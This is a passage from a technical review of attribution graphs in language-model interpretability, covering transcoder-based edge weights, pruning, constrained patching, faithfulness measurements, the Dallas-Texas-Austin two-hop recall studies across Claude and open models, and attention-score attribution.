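The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

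A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is a linear weight:

w(s→t) = Σ (decoder of s for layer ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · (encoder of t)

The sum runs over the layers from the source's own up to the last one before the target's. The matrix J maps a vector from where the source writes it to where the target reads it. The residual stream carries the vector unchanged, and each attention head on the way adds a transformed copy, scaled by its frozen attention weight. The edge therefore covers every route between the two features that doesn't pass through another MLP layer.

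A target's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, the value that goes into JumpReLU. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open implementation that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "basketball" feature at layer 5 has three inputs. One is a "Michael Jordan" feature that reads at layer 3. Its decoders for layers 3 and 4 contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to the weight of its edge to the "basketball" feature, for a total of 0.5.

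| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge to "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Sport" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |

The basketball feature's preactivation is 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active at 3.5. Switching off "Michael Jordan" removes its edge of 2.0, so the activation falls to 1.5. Switching off "sport" as well would leave 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the basketball feature would turn off.

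The same calculation gives the effect on the output. Suppose the basketball feature raises the logit of "basketball" with a weight of 0.6, and the Michael Jordan feature also has a direct edge of 0.4 to that logit. Switching off the Michael Jordan feature lowers the logit by 1.6, of which 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 comes through the basketball feature and 0.4 comes through the direct edge. These predictions are exact for the local replacement model. In the original model, the later MLP layers receive a changed input and may respond in ways that the graph doesn't predict.

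### Pruning and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target. In the invented example, this gives "Michael Jordan" 57% of the influence on the basketball feature, "sport" 34% and the error node 9%. If M is the matrix of all these shares, the influence of each node on every other node through paths of any length is

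B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained at the default setting and 236 at a more lenient one that kept about 95% of the influence. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two large edges that cancel each other both count as important.

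A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of features, many of which do nearly the same thing. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers merged the three into one supernode.

Lindsey and colleagues group features by hand, since no automatic method they tried was good enough. They also label features by hand, mainly by looking at texts that activate them, and these labels can be wrong. In a study of addition, they first labeled a feature as "sums ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could detect this mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but there is no comparable way to check what counts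 as a "Texas" feature. To reduce the risk of fitting the labels to the results, they fix labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

### Constrained patching

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the mechanisms it shows need to be tested in the original model. The basic test is to change a feature's activation, for example from 4 to −4, and observe the effect. This is harder with cross-layer features. A feature at layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model, part of what layer 3 does could be a response to layer 2. If we change layer 2's output, let layer 3 respond, and then add the feature's own change to layer 3, we count the same effect twice.

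Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher chooses a range of layers, calculates in advance how the changed activation alters each MLP output in that range, and fixes the outputs at those values. The layers after the range then run normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen. Within the range, no MLP layer can respond to the change, so nothing counts twice. (An alternative called iterative patching recalculates the features layer by layer, which captures these responses but allows errors to build up. Hanna and colleagues use it as the default in circuit-tracer.)

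However, this also makes part of the test circular. If the range ends at the layer where the target feature reads, the effect on the target is the same sum of dot products that defined the edge. In the invented example, the basketball feature would lose exactly 2.0 in the original model too, even if the model never used that feature.

Suppressing a feature tests the graph mainly through the effects further downstream. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of a word. Suppressing A lowers B more or less automatically. Whether C and the word's probability also fall depends on the original model's later MLP layers, which the researcher hasn't held fixed. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's output the most important evidence, because it doesn't require interpreting features and the method doesn't guarantee it.

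A specific change in the output is more convincing than a drop in the right answer's probability, since almost any damage to a model can cause such a drop. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the second number's last digit twice. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, and they warn against reading too much into such patterns.

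The researchers also choose how strongly to change the features in these tests, and at which layers. They often have to push features to negative multiples of their original activation, because setting them to zero has too little effect. They typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. The results therefore show that a group of features can influence the output in the predicted direction, but give little evidence of how much the group contributes in a normal run.

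### Measurements of faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. This agreement is partly built into the method, because they fixed the MLP outputs for three layers and direct effects within that range are bound to match.

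A stricter experiment compared how the same disturbance spread through the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement then declined from layer to layer, and the changes differed even more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders were no better and in some respects worse. The graphs are therefore most reliable for single steps between nearby layers, but a two-hop chain has several steps and may span most of the model.

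*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports the least favorable results for transcoders. It covers 13 open per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The paper compares the Jacobian of an MLP layer, which describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input, with the Jacobian of its transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely resemble a single neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

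The remaining features also depended heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features in one run had a close match in the other, and about half of those resembled a neuron. If a feature doesn't reappear in a second training run, it's hard to argue that it is a basic unit of the model's computation.

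Shabalin and Piotrowski also question whether transcoders are needed. They confirmed an earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that neurons perform worse than transcoders when one keeps only the most active ones. But after they trained a simple linear correction for the neurons' combined output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original with neurons than with transcoders. Transcoders were still better at picking out narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none.

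It is unclear how far this undermines attribution graphs. The Jacobian test covers only small changes, whereas steering experiments make large ones, and a concept spread over many neurons can't resemble any single neuron. The evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary and comes from only two of them, but it is consistent with the other results, since features that write more strongly to later layers resemble neurons less.

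These results are also compatible with successful interventions. If adding a "California" feature changes the answer to "Sacramento", the later layers of the original model must respond to that direction. The intervention provides little evidence about the edges leading into the feature, which depend on the transcoder's encoder. The steps after an intermediate fact therefore tend to have better support than the steps before it.

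Judging a replacement model takes more than one score. One common measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For one sample prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried to improve a set of GPT-2 transcoders by training them to reproduce the model's predictions. This reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and GPT-2's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

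### What the graphs leave out

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph can show what a head copied but not why the head read from that position. For example, a model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out that a head attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". On multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but leaves out how the model recognised that option as correct. Newer work has begun to trace attention patterns as well.

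Error nodes can also stop researchers from tracing a path. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node at those letters was an error node, so the researchers couldn't find out what triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do badly on such unusual text. A graph also shows only active features by default, so it doesn't show when the model answers because something has kept a "can't answer" feature off.

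Attribution graphs may lose some structure because their features are sparse. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition contain many separate features for particular combinations, such as 6 + 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric shape in this way, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. Similarly, if a model uses one linear map to get from any country to its capital, a graph might show only a connection between one country and one city, and not the general rule.

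Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. They treat the examples as existence proofs. A graph with an intermediate step can show that a model takes such a step on one prompt, but we can't use these examples to estimate how often it does.

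## The Dallas, Texas, Austin graph and its repetition in open models

Lindsey and colleagues open their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the attribution graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The example has since become a standard test case, and by 2026 several groups had looked for the same steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, in open models. These repetitions help show how far the finding extends beyond one prompt and one model.

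### The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. After pruning the graph, the researchers sorted the remaining features into labelled groups. Some groups respond to words in the prompt, such as "Dallas" and "capital". One responds to Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. Others are named for their effect on the output. The "say a capital" features make the model more likely to name a capital, and the "say Austin" features make it more likely to write "Austin".

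Three paths lead to the answer:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin
- Dallas → Austin, with no Texas in between

Two-step reasoning has to combine the Texas path with the capital path, because Texas alone would fit Houston as well as Austin, and "say a capital" alone would also fit Sacramento. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude does reason in two steps on this prompt, but also uses the shortcut.

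Features that depend on the city can only be active at the last two positions, "Dallas" and "is".

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) report that a feature they named "Say (capital)", in layer 20 of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, is active at "is" in the Dallas prompt. Its activation there is only 3.6, compared with about 63 just before the word "capital" in another sentence, so it may promote the word "capital" more than the names of capitals.

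### Inhibition experiments

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited one group of features at a time in Claude itself, by holding each feature at a negative multiple of its normal activation.

Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that aren't names of capitals.

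One would expect this if Claude works out the state and the type of answer separately. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the effects on other groups, because constrained patching guarantees some of those effects.

Even the answers don't distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut. Both routes start at "Dallas", so inhibiting that group disrupts both. A model that relied entirely on the shortcut could also stop answering "Austin" and name another capital instead.

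### Swapping the state

Replacing one state's features with another's targets the intermediate step more directly. To find the replacement features, Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This graph has the same structure, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

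They did the same with features for other places. Some swaps, all to places that aren't US states, needed a stronger injection of the new features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit this prompt activates. The model may also give those answers a lower probability to begin with. Birardi and Paulo suspect this is why swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked in Gemma 2 2B.

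A successful swap is better evidence for the second hop, from state to capital, than for the first, from city to state, because the researchers put California into the network themselves. The claim that Claude normally gets from Dallas to Texas depends on the graph and the inhibition experiments.

The swap also can't tell us how much of the normal answer depends on the shortcut, because the result depends on how strongly the researchers change the features. A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose that in a normal run the Texas path adds T to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds D, while the capital path supports all capitals equally. The swap sets the Texas features to −m times their normal activation and the California features to s times theirs. If contributions simply add up, and California supports "Sacramento" as strongly as Texas supports "Austin", then

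support for "Austin" = D − mT

support for "Sacramento" = sT

"Sacramento" wins if (s + m)T > D. Written as the Texas path's share of the normal support, the condition is

T / (T + D) > 1 / (1 + s + m)

If the researchers remove Texas and add California at its normal strength (s = 1, m = 0), a successful swap means that the Texas path supplied more than half of the support. With s = 2 and m = 2, the path only has to supply more than a fifth. The one-fifth threshold also applies to the swap that Zahedi and colleagues used in Gemma 3 4B, where s was 4 and m was 0.

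Real networks aren't this linear, so these thresholds are only a rough guide. But the swaps in Claude pushed the Texas features to negative values, so their results are compatible with a large shortcut. Finding the lowest swap strength that changes the answer would be more informative than showing that some strength changes it.

### A graph from Gemma 2 2B

Before circuit-tracer's release in May 2025, its developers used it to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

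The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues includes a Gemma 2 2B graph for a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features activate first, followed by "say Austin" features, while other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin. Gemma 2 2B, which Lindsey and colleagues call relatively weak, therefore combines a Texas step with a shortcut, as Claude does.

The rewording puts "capital" after "Dallas", so the hidden state at "Dallas" is the same as it would be if the rest of the sentence were about the state's governor. Any step specific to capitals therefore has to happen at a later word.

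This makes it less likely that the shortcut in Gemma is a stored answer to the whole question. The shortcut seems more likely to be a general association between two Texan cities, which later layers combine with "capital". The rewording also suggests that where a model takes the second hop may depend on word order. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that Gemma 3 4B uses information at the city's token to compute the capital, but they used prompts in which "capital" comes first.

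A direct path can be an artefact of cross-layer features, which may skip steps that the model takes. Anthropic's first Gemma graphs used single-layer transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope project. If the graph in the joint review did too, cross-layer features can't explain its direct path. Feature labels may also be too narrow. If a feature labelled "Dallas" also responds to other places in Texas, the seemingly direct path runs partly through a representation of Texas.

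### The same groups among ordinary neurons

All of these graphs depend on transcoders, which could introduce structure that the model doesn't have. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the circuit among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using the model's own neurons introduces no reconstruction error, so the graph needs no error nodes.

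They score each neuron by

score = activation × (change in the target per unit of activation)

where the target is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. To compute the second factor, they treat the attention weights, the normalisation and the neurons' nonlinear functions as constants, so that one backward pass scores every neuron.

Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their influence on the output, whereas Ameisen and colleagues kept the most active ones in their less favourable test of neurons. Arora and colleagues tested their selection on a grammar task in which the model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right form.

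For the two-hop study, they wrote 50 questions about state capitals in the style of the Dallas prompt. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a score of at least 0.5% of the target. From these, the researchers picked 23 by hand because their automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (of 0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
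| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The neurons' layers mostly follow the order expected from Claude's graph, with the Dallas neurons first, then the Texas neurons, and the "say Austin" neurons last. One of the two Texas neurons is in layer 6, close to the layer where Zahedi and colleagues could first read the state in Gemma 3 4B.

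Some of the labels are imprecise, however. According to the descriptions, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various locations in Texas, so the second is arguably already a Texas neuron. One "say Austin" neuron is described as promoting words that end in "un".

The match between these groups' labels and those in Claude is not very surprising, because Arora and colleagues had a lot of freedom in choosing neurons. They knew Claude's groups when they chose 23 of 257 neurons, and they had also excluded 12 other neurons from their circuits by hand. They call the match striking because the model and units are different.

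The steering results are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a single factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all but "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fits the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Because the researchers chose the factor separately for each group, the experiment shows that these neurons can change the answer but not how much they normally contribute.

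They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. The neuron is in layer 23, and its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions (from "Austin" to "Texas" in the Dallas case). These factors are much milder than a negative multiple, and the result covers the whole dataset instead of one example.

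Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. But the neuron could simply favour capitals over other types of answer. In that case, the model may answer "Texas" without the neuron because it has the state available, and the mapping from Texas to Austin happens elsewhere.

### Grouping neurons automatically

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the manual selection with a system that groups neurons and labels the groups. For each neuron, ADAG records how much each word in the prompt contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate answer. It groups neurons that are similar on both measures across the dataset. The researchers set the number of groups (64 for the capital questions), and language models write the labels.

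They also measured how well such labels describe their groups. A second model reads a label and predicts which words activate the group and which answers it supports. For a hand-made "Texas" group, the predictions from automatic labels had correlations of 0.87 and nearly 1.00 with the true values. For "say Austin", the correlations were only 0.44 and 0.60. So "Texas" describes its neurons fairly accurately, while "say Austin" covers much less of what its group does.

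Arora and colleagues tested the automatic groups in Llama by setting the neurons of one group at a time to zero. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Label of the group set to zero | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas (93.4%) |
| Dallas Texas | Austin (52.7%), then Oklahoma (22.1%) |
| Not southern capitals | Austin (98.4%) |

Most of the other groups had little effect on their own. The "not southern capitals" group slightly suppresses the correct answer, so removing it makes the model more confident. "Oklahoma" is also the first word of "Oklahoma City", so the model may have switched to the capital of a neighbouring state.

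These numbers come closer to measuring a group's normal contribution than the experiments in Claude do, because setting a group to zero removes its contribution without reversing it. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the odds of "Austin" against all other answers drop from about 28:1 to about 1.1:1. That is a large effect, but "Austin" is still the most likely answer. The remaining support could come from a shortcut, neurons in other groups, or attention heads, which ADAG doesn't include as units.

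The group contains both the city and the state, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. The grouping may result from how ADAG compares neurons. On the Dallas question, the word "Dallas" could activate both a Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron, and both could support "Austin". If no other question in the dataset is about Texas, ADAG has little information to tell them apart. Several questions about different Texan cities would help, since a Dallas neuron should respond only to the one about Dallas, while a Texas neuron should respond to all of them.

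### One hundred capital questions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran the largest search for the intermediate step itself in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They returned to Gemma 2 2B and its single-layer transcoders and wrote 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". The bridge entity is a US state in half of the prompts and a country in the other half.

Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel and colleagues instead used GPT-5 mini, at a cost of about five cents per graph. GPT-5 mini described each feature based on five texts that activate the feature and the words it promotes, then sorted the descriptions into groups. Each graph kept only its roughly 40 to 80 most influential nodes.

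The labels included a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found that two contained features for the bridge entity that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and one had none. So on this kind of question, features for the unstated state or country are almost always among the most influential.

The 97 warrants a little caution because GPT-5 mini was shown the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers while it sorted the features, and it could surely have named Birmingham's state. It was also instructed to keep intermediate reasoning steps in the group names. This could have led it to give some unclear features the expected label. The count also included any group whose name matched the bridge entity, so a "say Texas" group would count even though its features promote "Texas" as an answer.

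The interventions reduce this concern. Setting the bridge entity's group to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it generally raised that probability. We would expect the opposite if these features only promoted "Texas" as a competing answer. The effects had the same direction whether Gemma had answered the prompt correctly or not, so a model can represent the bridge entity and make some use of it but still give the wrong answer.

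Patel and colleagues acknowledge that capital questions are a relatively simple case. They also labelled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model rate how interesting each one was. They then reviewed ten graphs by hand and thought two were interesting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The sentence doesn't mention water, but the graph contains many features for rivers and streams, and Gemma's longer continuation names a river. The idea of a river is also an unstated intermediate step, though a looser one than a bridge entity.

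### Swaps between all fifty states

Birardi and Paulo tested swaps on a much larger scale, also in Gemma 2 2B but with cross-layer features. Their method groups features by how they respond to a few short test sentences, such as one describing Texas and one describing its capital.

Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of only 30% on the Dallas prompt. For this prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which carry about 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. In a graph that people had labelled by hand, 21 features in five groups carry 30% of the influence, so most of it runs through features outside those groups.

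To swap one state for another, they suppressed the features for the first state's question and amplified the corresponding features from the second's. They let attention change in response, so the effect had to pass through the model's normal computation. When they swapped each of the other 49 states for Texas, the automatic groups produced "Austin" in 40 cases, the hand-made groups in 38, and random features in none. Choosing the most influential features worked in at most 6 cases, even with about 100 features per swap.

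They then ran every possible swap between two states, as well as three other kinds of two-hop question. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the first token of the target answer.

| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
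| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of the painter of a work | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The comparison with random features is convincing because the random sets had the same number of features in the same layers. The comparison with the most influential features is less convincing because many of those features probably respond to "capital" or "state", which both questions share, and swapping them doesn't change the state.

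Birardi and Paulo tried swapping up to seven combinations of features for each pair of states: those for the city, the state or the answer, any two of these, or all three. They counted a pair as a success if any combination worked. Swapping only the answer features, for example "say Austin" for "say Sacramento", would leave the state features unchanged and could still succeed, so the 72.8% success rate doesn't measure how often Gemma answers by going through the state. Swapping all three was the best choice in 15% of the pairs.

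The researchers also made strong changes. By default, they amplified the new features to 20 times their original activation, and if a swap failed, they searched for a strength that worked. In the simplified calculation above, swapping the state alone with s = 20 would succeed even if the route through the state supplied only about 5% of the normal support. Reporting the state-only swaps separately, at normal strength, would come much closer to measuring how much Gemma relies on the intermediate step.

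## How the earlier account and the graphs fit together

The earlier account describes fact recall in terms of layers and attention heads, while attribution graphs use features and edges. The graphs haven't replaced the earlier account, which *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* still calls canonical in 2026, with additive mechanisms as a refinement. The two accounts are easiest to compare on a prompt about a single fact, because the earlier one was developed using such prompts.

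### The Michael Jordan graph

Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer research model, which gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. Two main paths lead to the answer:

- The words "plays" and "sport" activate "sport" and "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports.
- Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate features related to basketball, which raise "basketball" and lower "football".

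Some groups, including "Michael Jordan", also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit. Ameisen and colleagues attribute these edges to attention heads alone, which means that the information the heads copy raises the "basketball" logit without further processing by an MLP layer.

When the researchers suppressed either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group, the logit of "basketball" changed a lot and the other group changed comparatively little. They take this as confirmation that the paths run in parallel. But "sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt, so suppressing features at "sport" can't affect anything at the name. Only suppressing the "Michael Jordan" group tests whether one group affects the other.

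The graph resembles the circuit that the Google DeepMind team found for athletes in Pythia 2.8B. In both models, early layers combine the parts of the name and later components extract the sport from the result. The 18-layer model has a layer-1 feature that responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", alongside features for "Michael" and for other celebrities. One feature in the group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Mixed responses like this were partly why Pythia's neurons were hard to interpret, and using sparse features has evidently not removed them all.

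The direct edge from "Michael Jordan" also has a counterpart in Pythia, where head 20 in layer 16 does much of the extraction. The Google DeepMind team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from this head's weights and the unembedding, and it still picked the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The next five most important heads got much of their effect by reading what this head had written at the name.

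The path from "sport" is harder to find in the Google DeepMind study because the team compared the logits of two sports and so missed whatever raises both equally. The attribution graph starts from the logit of "basketball" alone, so it includes this path.

A year before the graph, Anthropic had already tried to connect sparse features with the earlier account. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary experiment with a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer-9 hidden states of an 18-layer model. For the Jordan prompt, the researchers scored each feature i at "Jordan" by

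attribution = aᵢ · (dᵢ · ∇L)

where aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and ∇L describes how small changes in the hidden state affect the difference between the logits of "basketball" and "golf". One feature clearly scored highest. The texts that activate it most contain words like "layup" and "point guard". Babe Ruth and Serena Williams gave corresponding features for baseball and tennis.

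The researchers then calculated from the weights what each attention head would write if it read the basketball feature. Many heads would favour basketball words, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads would produce baseball words from the baseball feature and tennis words from the tennis feature. These heads are close to what Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads. The calculation shows what a head would copy if it attended to the name, but not whether it did so on this prompt.

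### The accounts part by part

| Earlier account | Attribution graphs | Evidence that they match |
|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | Features active at the subject | Partly tested: sport features found at three athletes' names by layer 9 |
| Attribute extraction | Edges that pass through attention | Partly tested: head weights turn sport features into the right words |
| Relation heads | "Say a sport" and "say a capital" features | Only suggestive |
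| Additive recall | Parallel paths to the answer | Tested by suppression on the Jordan prompt, with attention held fixed |

A pruned graph leaves out features that don't influence the answer, so a feature for Jordan's nationality would probably be missing from a graph about his sport. The list of all features active at "Jordan" before pruning would be a better place to look for enrichment. Cross-layer features also obscure the gradual build-up that the earlier studies measured, because one early feature can represent computation that several MLP layers do.

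For extraction, part of the match holds by definition, because any edge from "Jordan" to the last position has to pass through attention. We also want to know which heads carry it, but the original graphs add up the contributions of all heads and all chains of heads. An edge from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" therefore looks the same whether one head carries most of it or fifty heads share it.

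Relation heads and "say a capital" features both raise the logits of a whole category of answers. But relation heads are attention heads, whereas "say a capital" features describe the output of MLP layers. The features may correspond more closely to the MLP layers at the last position, which Chughtai and colleagues found also raise the logits of many possible answers. They suspect that these layers respond either to the relation heads or directly to information about the relation. One could test this by removing the relation heads and checking whether the "say a capital" features turn off. This test would require studying both in the same model, but so far the evidence about relation heads comes mainly from Pythia 2.8B, and the best-known "say a capital" features come from Claude.

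Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components independently raise the correct answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and together they favour the correct answer even where single components don't. Their toy example is a program that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 point if the number is even and 1 point if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 score above zero.

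The Jordan graph fits this definition fairly well. One path supports all sports and the other supports basketball, and the answer depends heavily on both. The negative edge to "football" adds to the earlier account, which described subject heads mainly by the attributes they raise.

The Dallas graph is only partly additive. Support for capitals and support for Texan places can be added at the end, as in the Jordan graph, but the step from Dallas to Texas has to come before the step from Texas to Austin. Additive recall could explain the shortcut and how the model combines "Texas" with "capital", but a second mechanism is needed to explain how the model uses a bridge entity to look up the answer.

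### What fixed attention patterns hide

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information about Jordan reached the last token, but not why the attention heads there attended to his name.

This is a serious omission for fact recall, because attention is central to extraction in the earlier account. Geva and colleagues found that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does, so it could influence how the heads read the subject.

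Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head would add 2.0 to the logit of "basketball" if it gave all its attention to "Jordan". The word "sport" raises the head's attention weight on the name from 0.1 to 0.9, so its contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The graph attributes the full 1.8 to "Michael Jordan" and none of it to "sport". If a researcher suppresses the "sport" features but keeps the attention pattern fixed, the head still contributes 1.8, whereas its contribution would fall to 0.2 if the pattern could change.

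Parallel paths in an attribution graph don't show whether a model selects the requested attribute or adds up partial evidence, because a model that selects through its attention weights would also produce them. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed in their suppression experiments, so these experiments can't distinguish selection from addition either. The Jordan graph is compatible with additive recall, but it would look much the same if "sport" worked mainly by directing attention.

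Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The word "National" had minimal influence on the output "DAG", and they think it mainly affected where other tokens attended.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this missing part. Before the softmax, a head at position q gives each position k that it can read a score:

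score(q, k) = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the hidden states at the two positions, and W_QK combines the head's query matrix, which acts on the reading position q, with its key matrix, which acts on k. (Many models also adjust these matrices for position, which complicates the formula.) A sparse autoencoder describes each hidden state as a sum of features, each with an activation a and a vector v, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

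score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢᵀ · W_QK · vⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

where i runs over the features at q and j over the features at k. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

In the invented example, suppose a "sport" feature at the last token has an activation of 4, an "athlete" feature at "Jordan" has an activation of 2, and the head's weights connect them with a strength of 0.55. The pair adds 4 × 2 × 0.55 = 4.4 to the score for "Jordan". The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of attention weights, so removing the pair divides the odds of attending to "Jordan" by e^4.4, or about 81. The attention weight on "Jordan" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The original graph missed this influence of "sport" on attention.

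Kamath and colleagues also measure how much each head h contributes to an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t:

head loading = a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · O_h · V_h · v_s) · (attention from t's position to s's position)

Here V_h and O_h are the matrices that determine what the head copies. This makes it possible to find the heads that contribute to an edge and then look up which pairs of features explain their attention. The method wouldn't work with the original graphs, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

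None of their case studies involves recalling a capital or an athlete's sport. The closest is the French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand" (big). We can write this as the triple (petit, opposite, grand). A limited set of attention heads carries the edges from "small" features to "large" features. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, "grand" became much less likely and the model started to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

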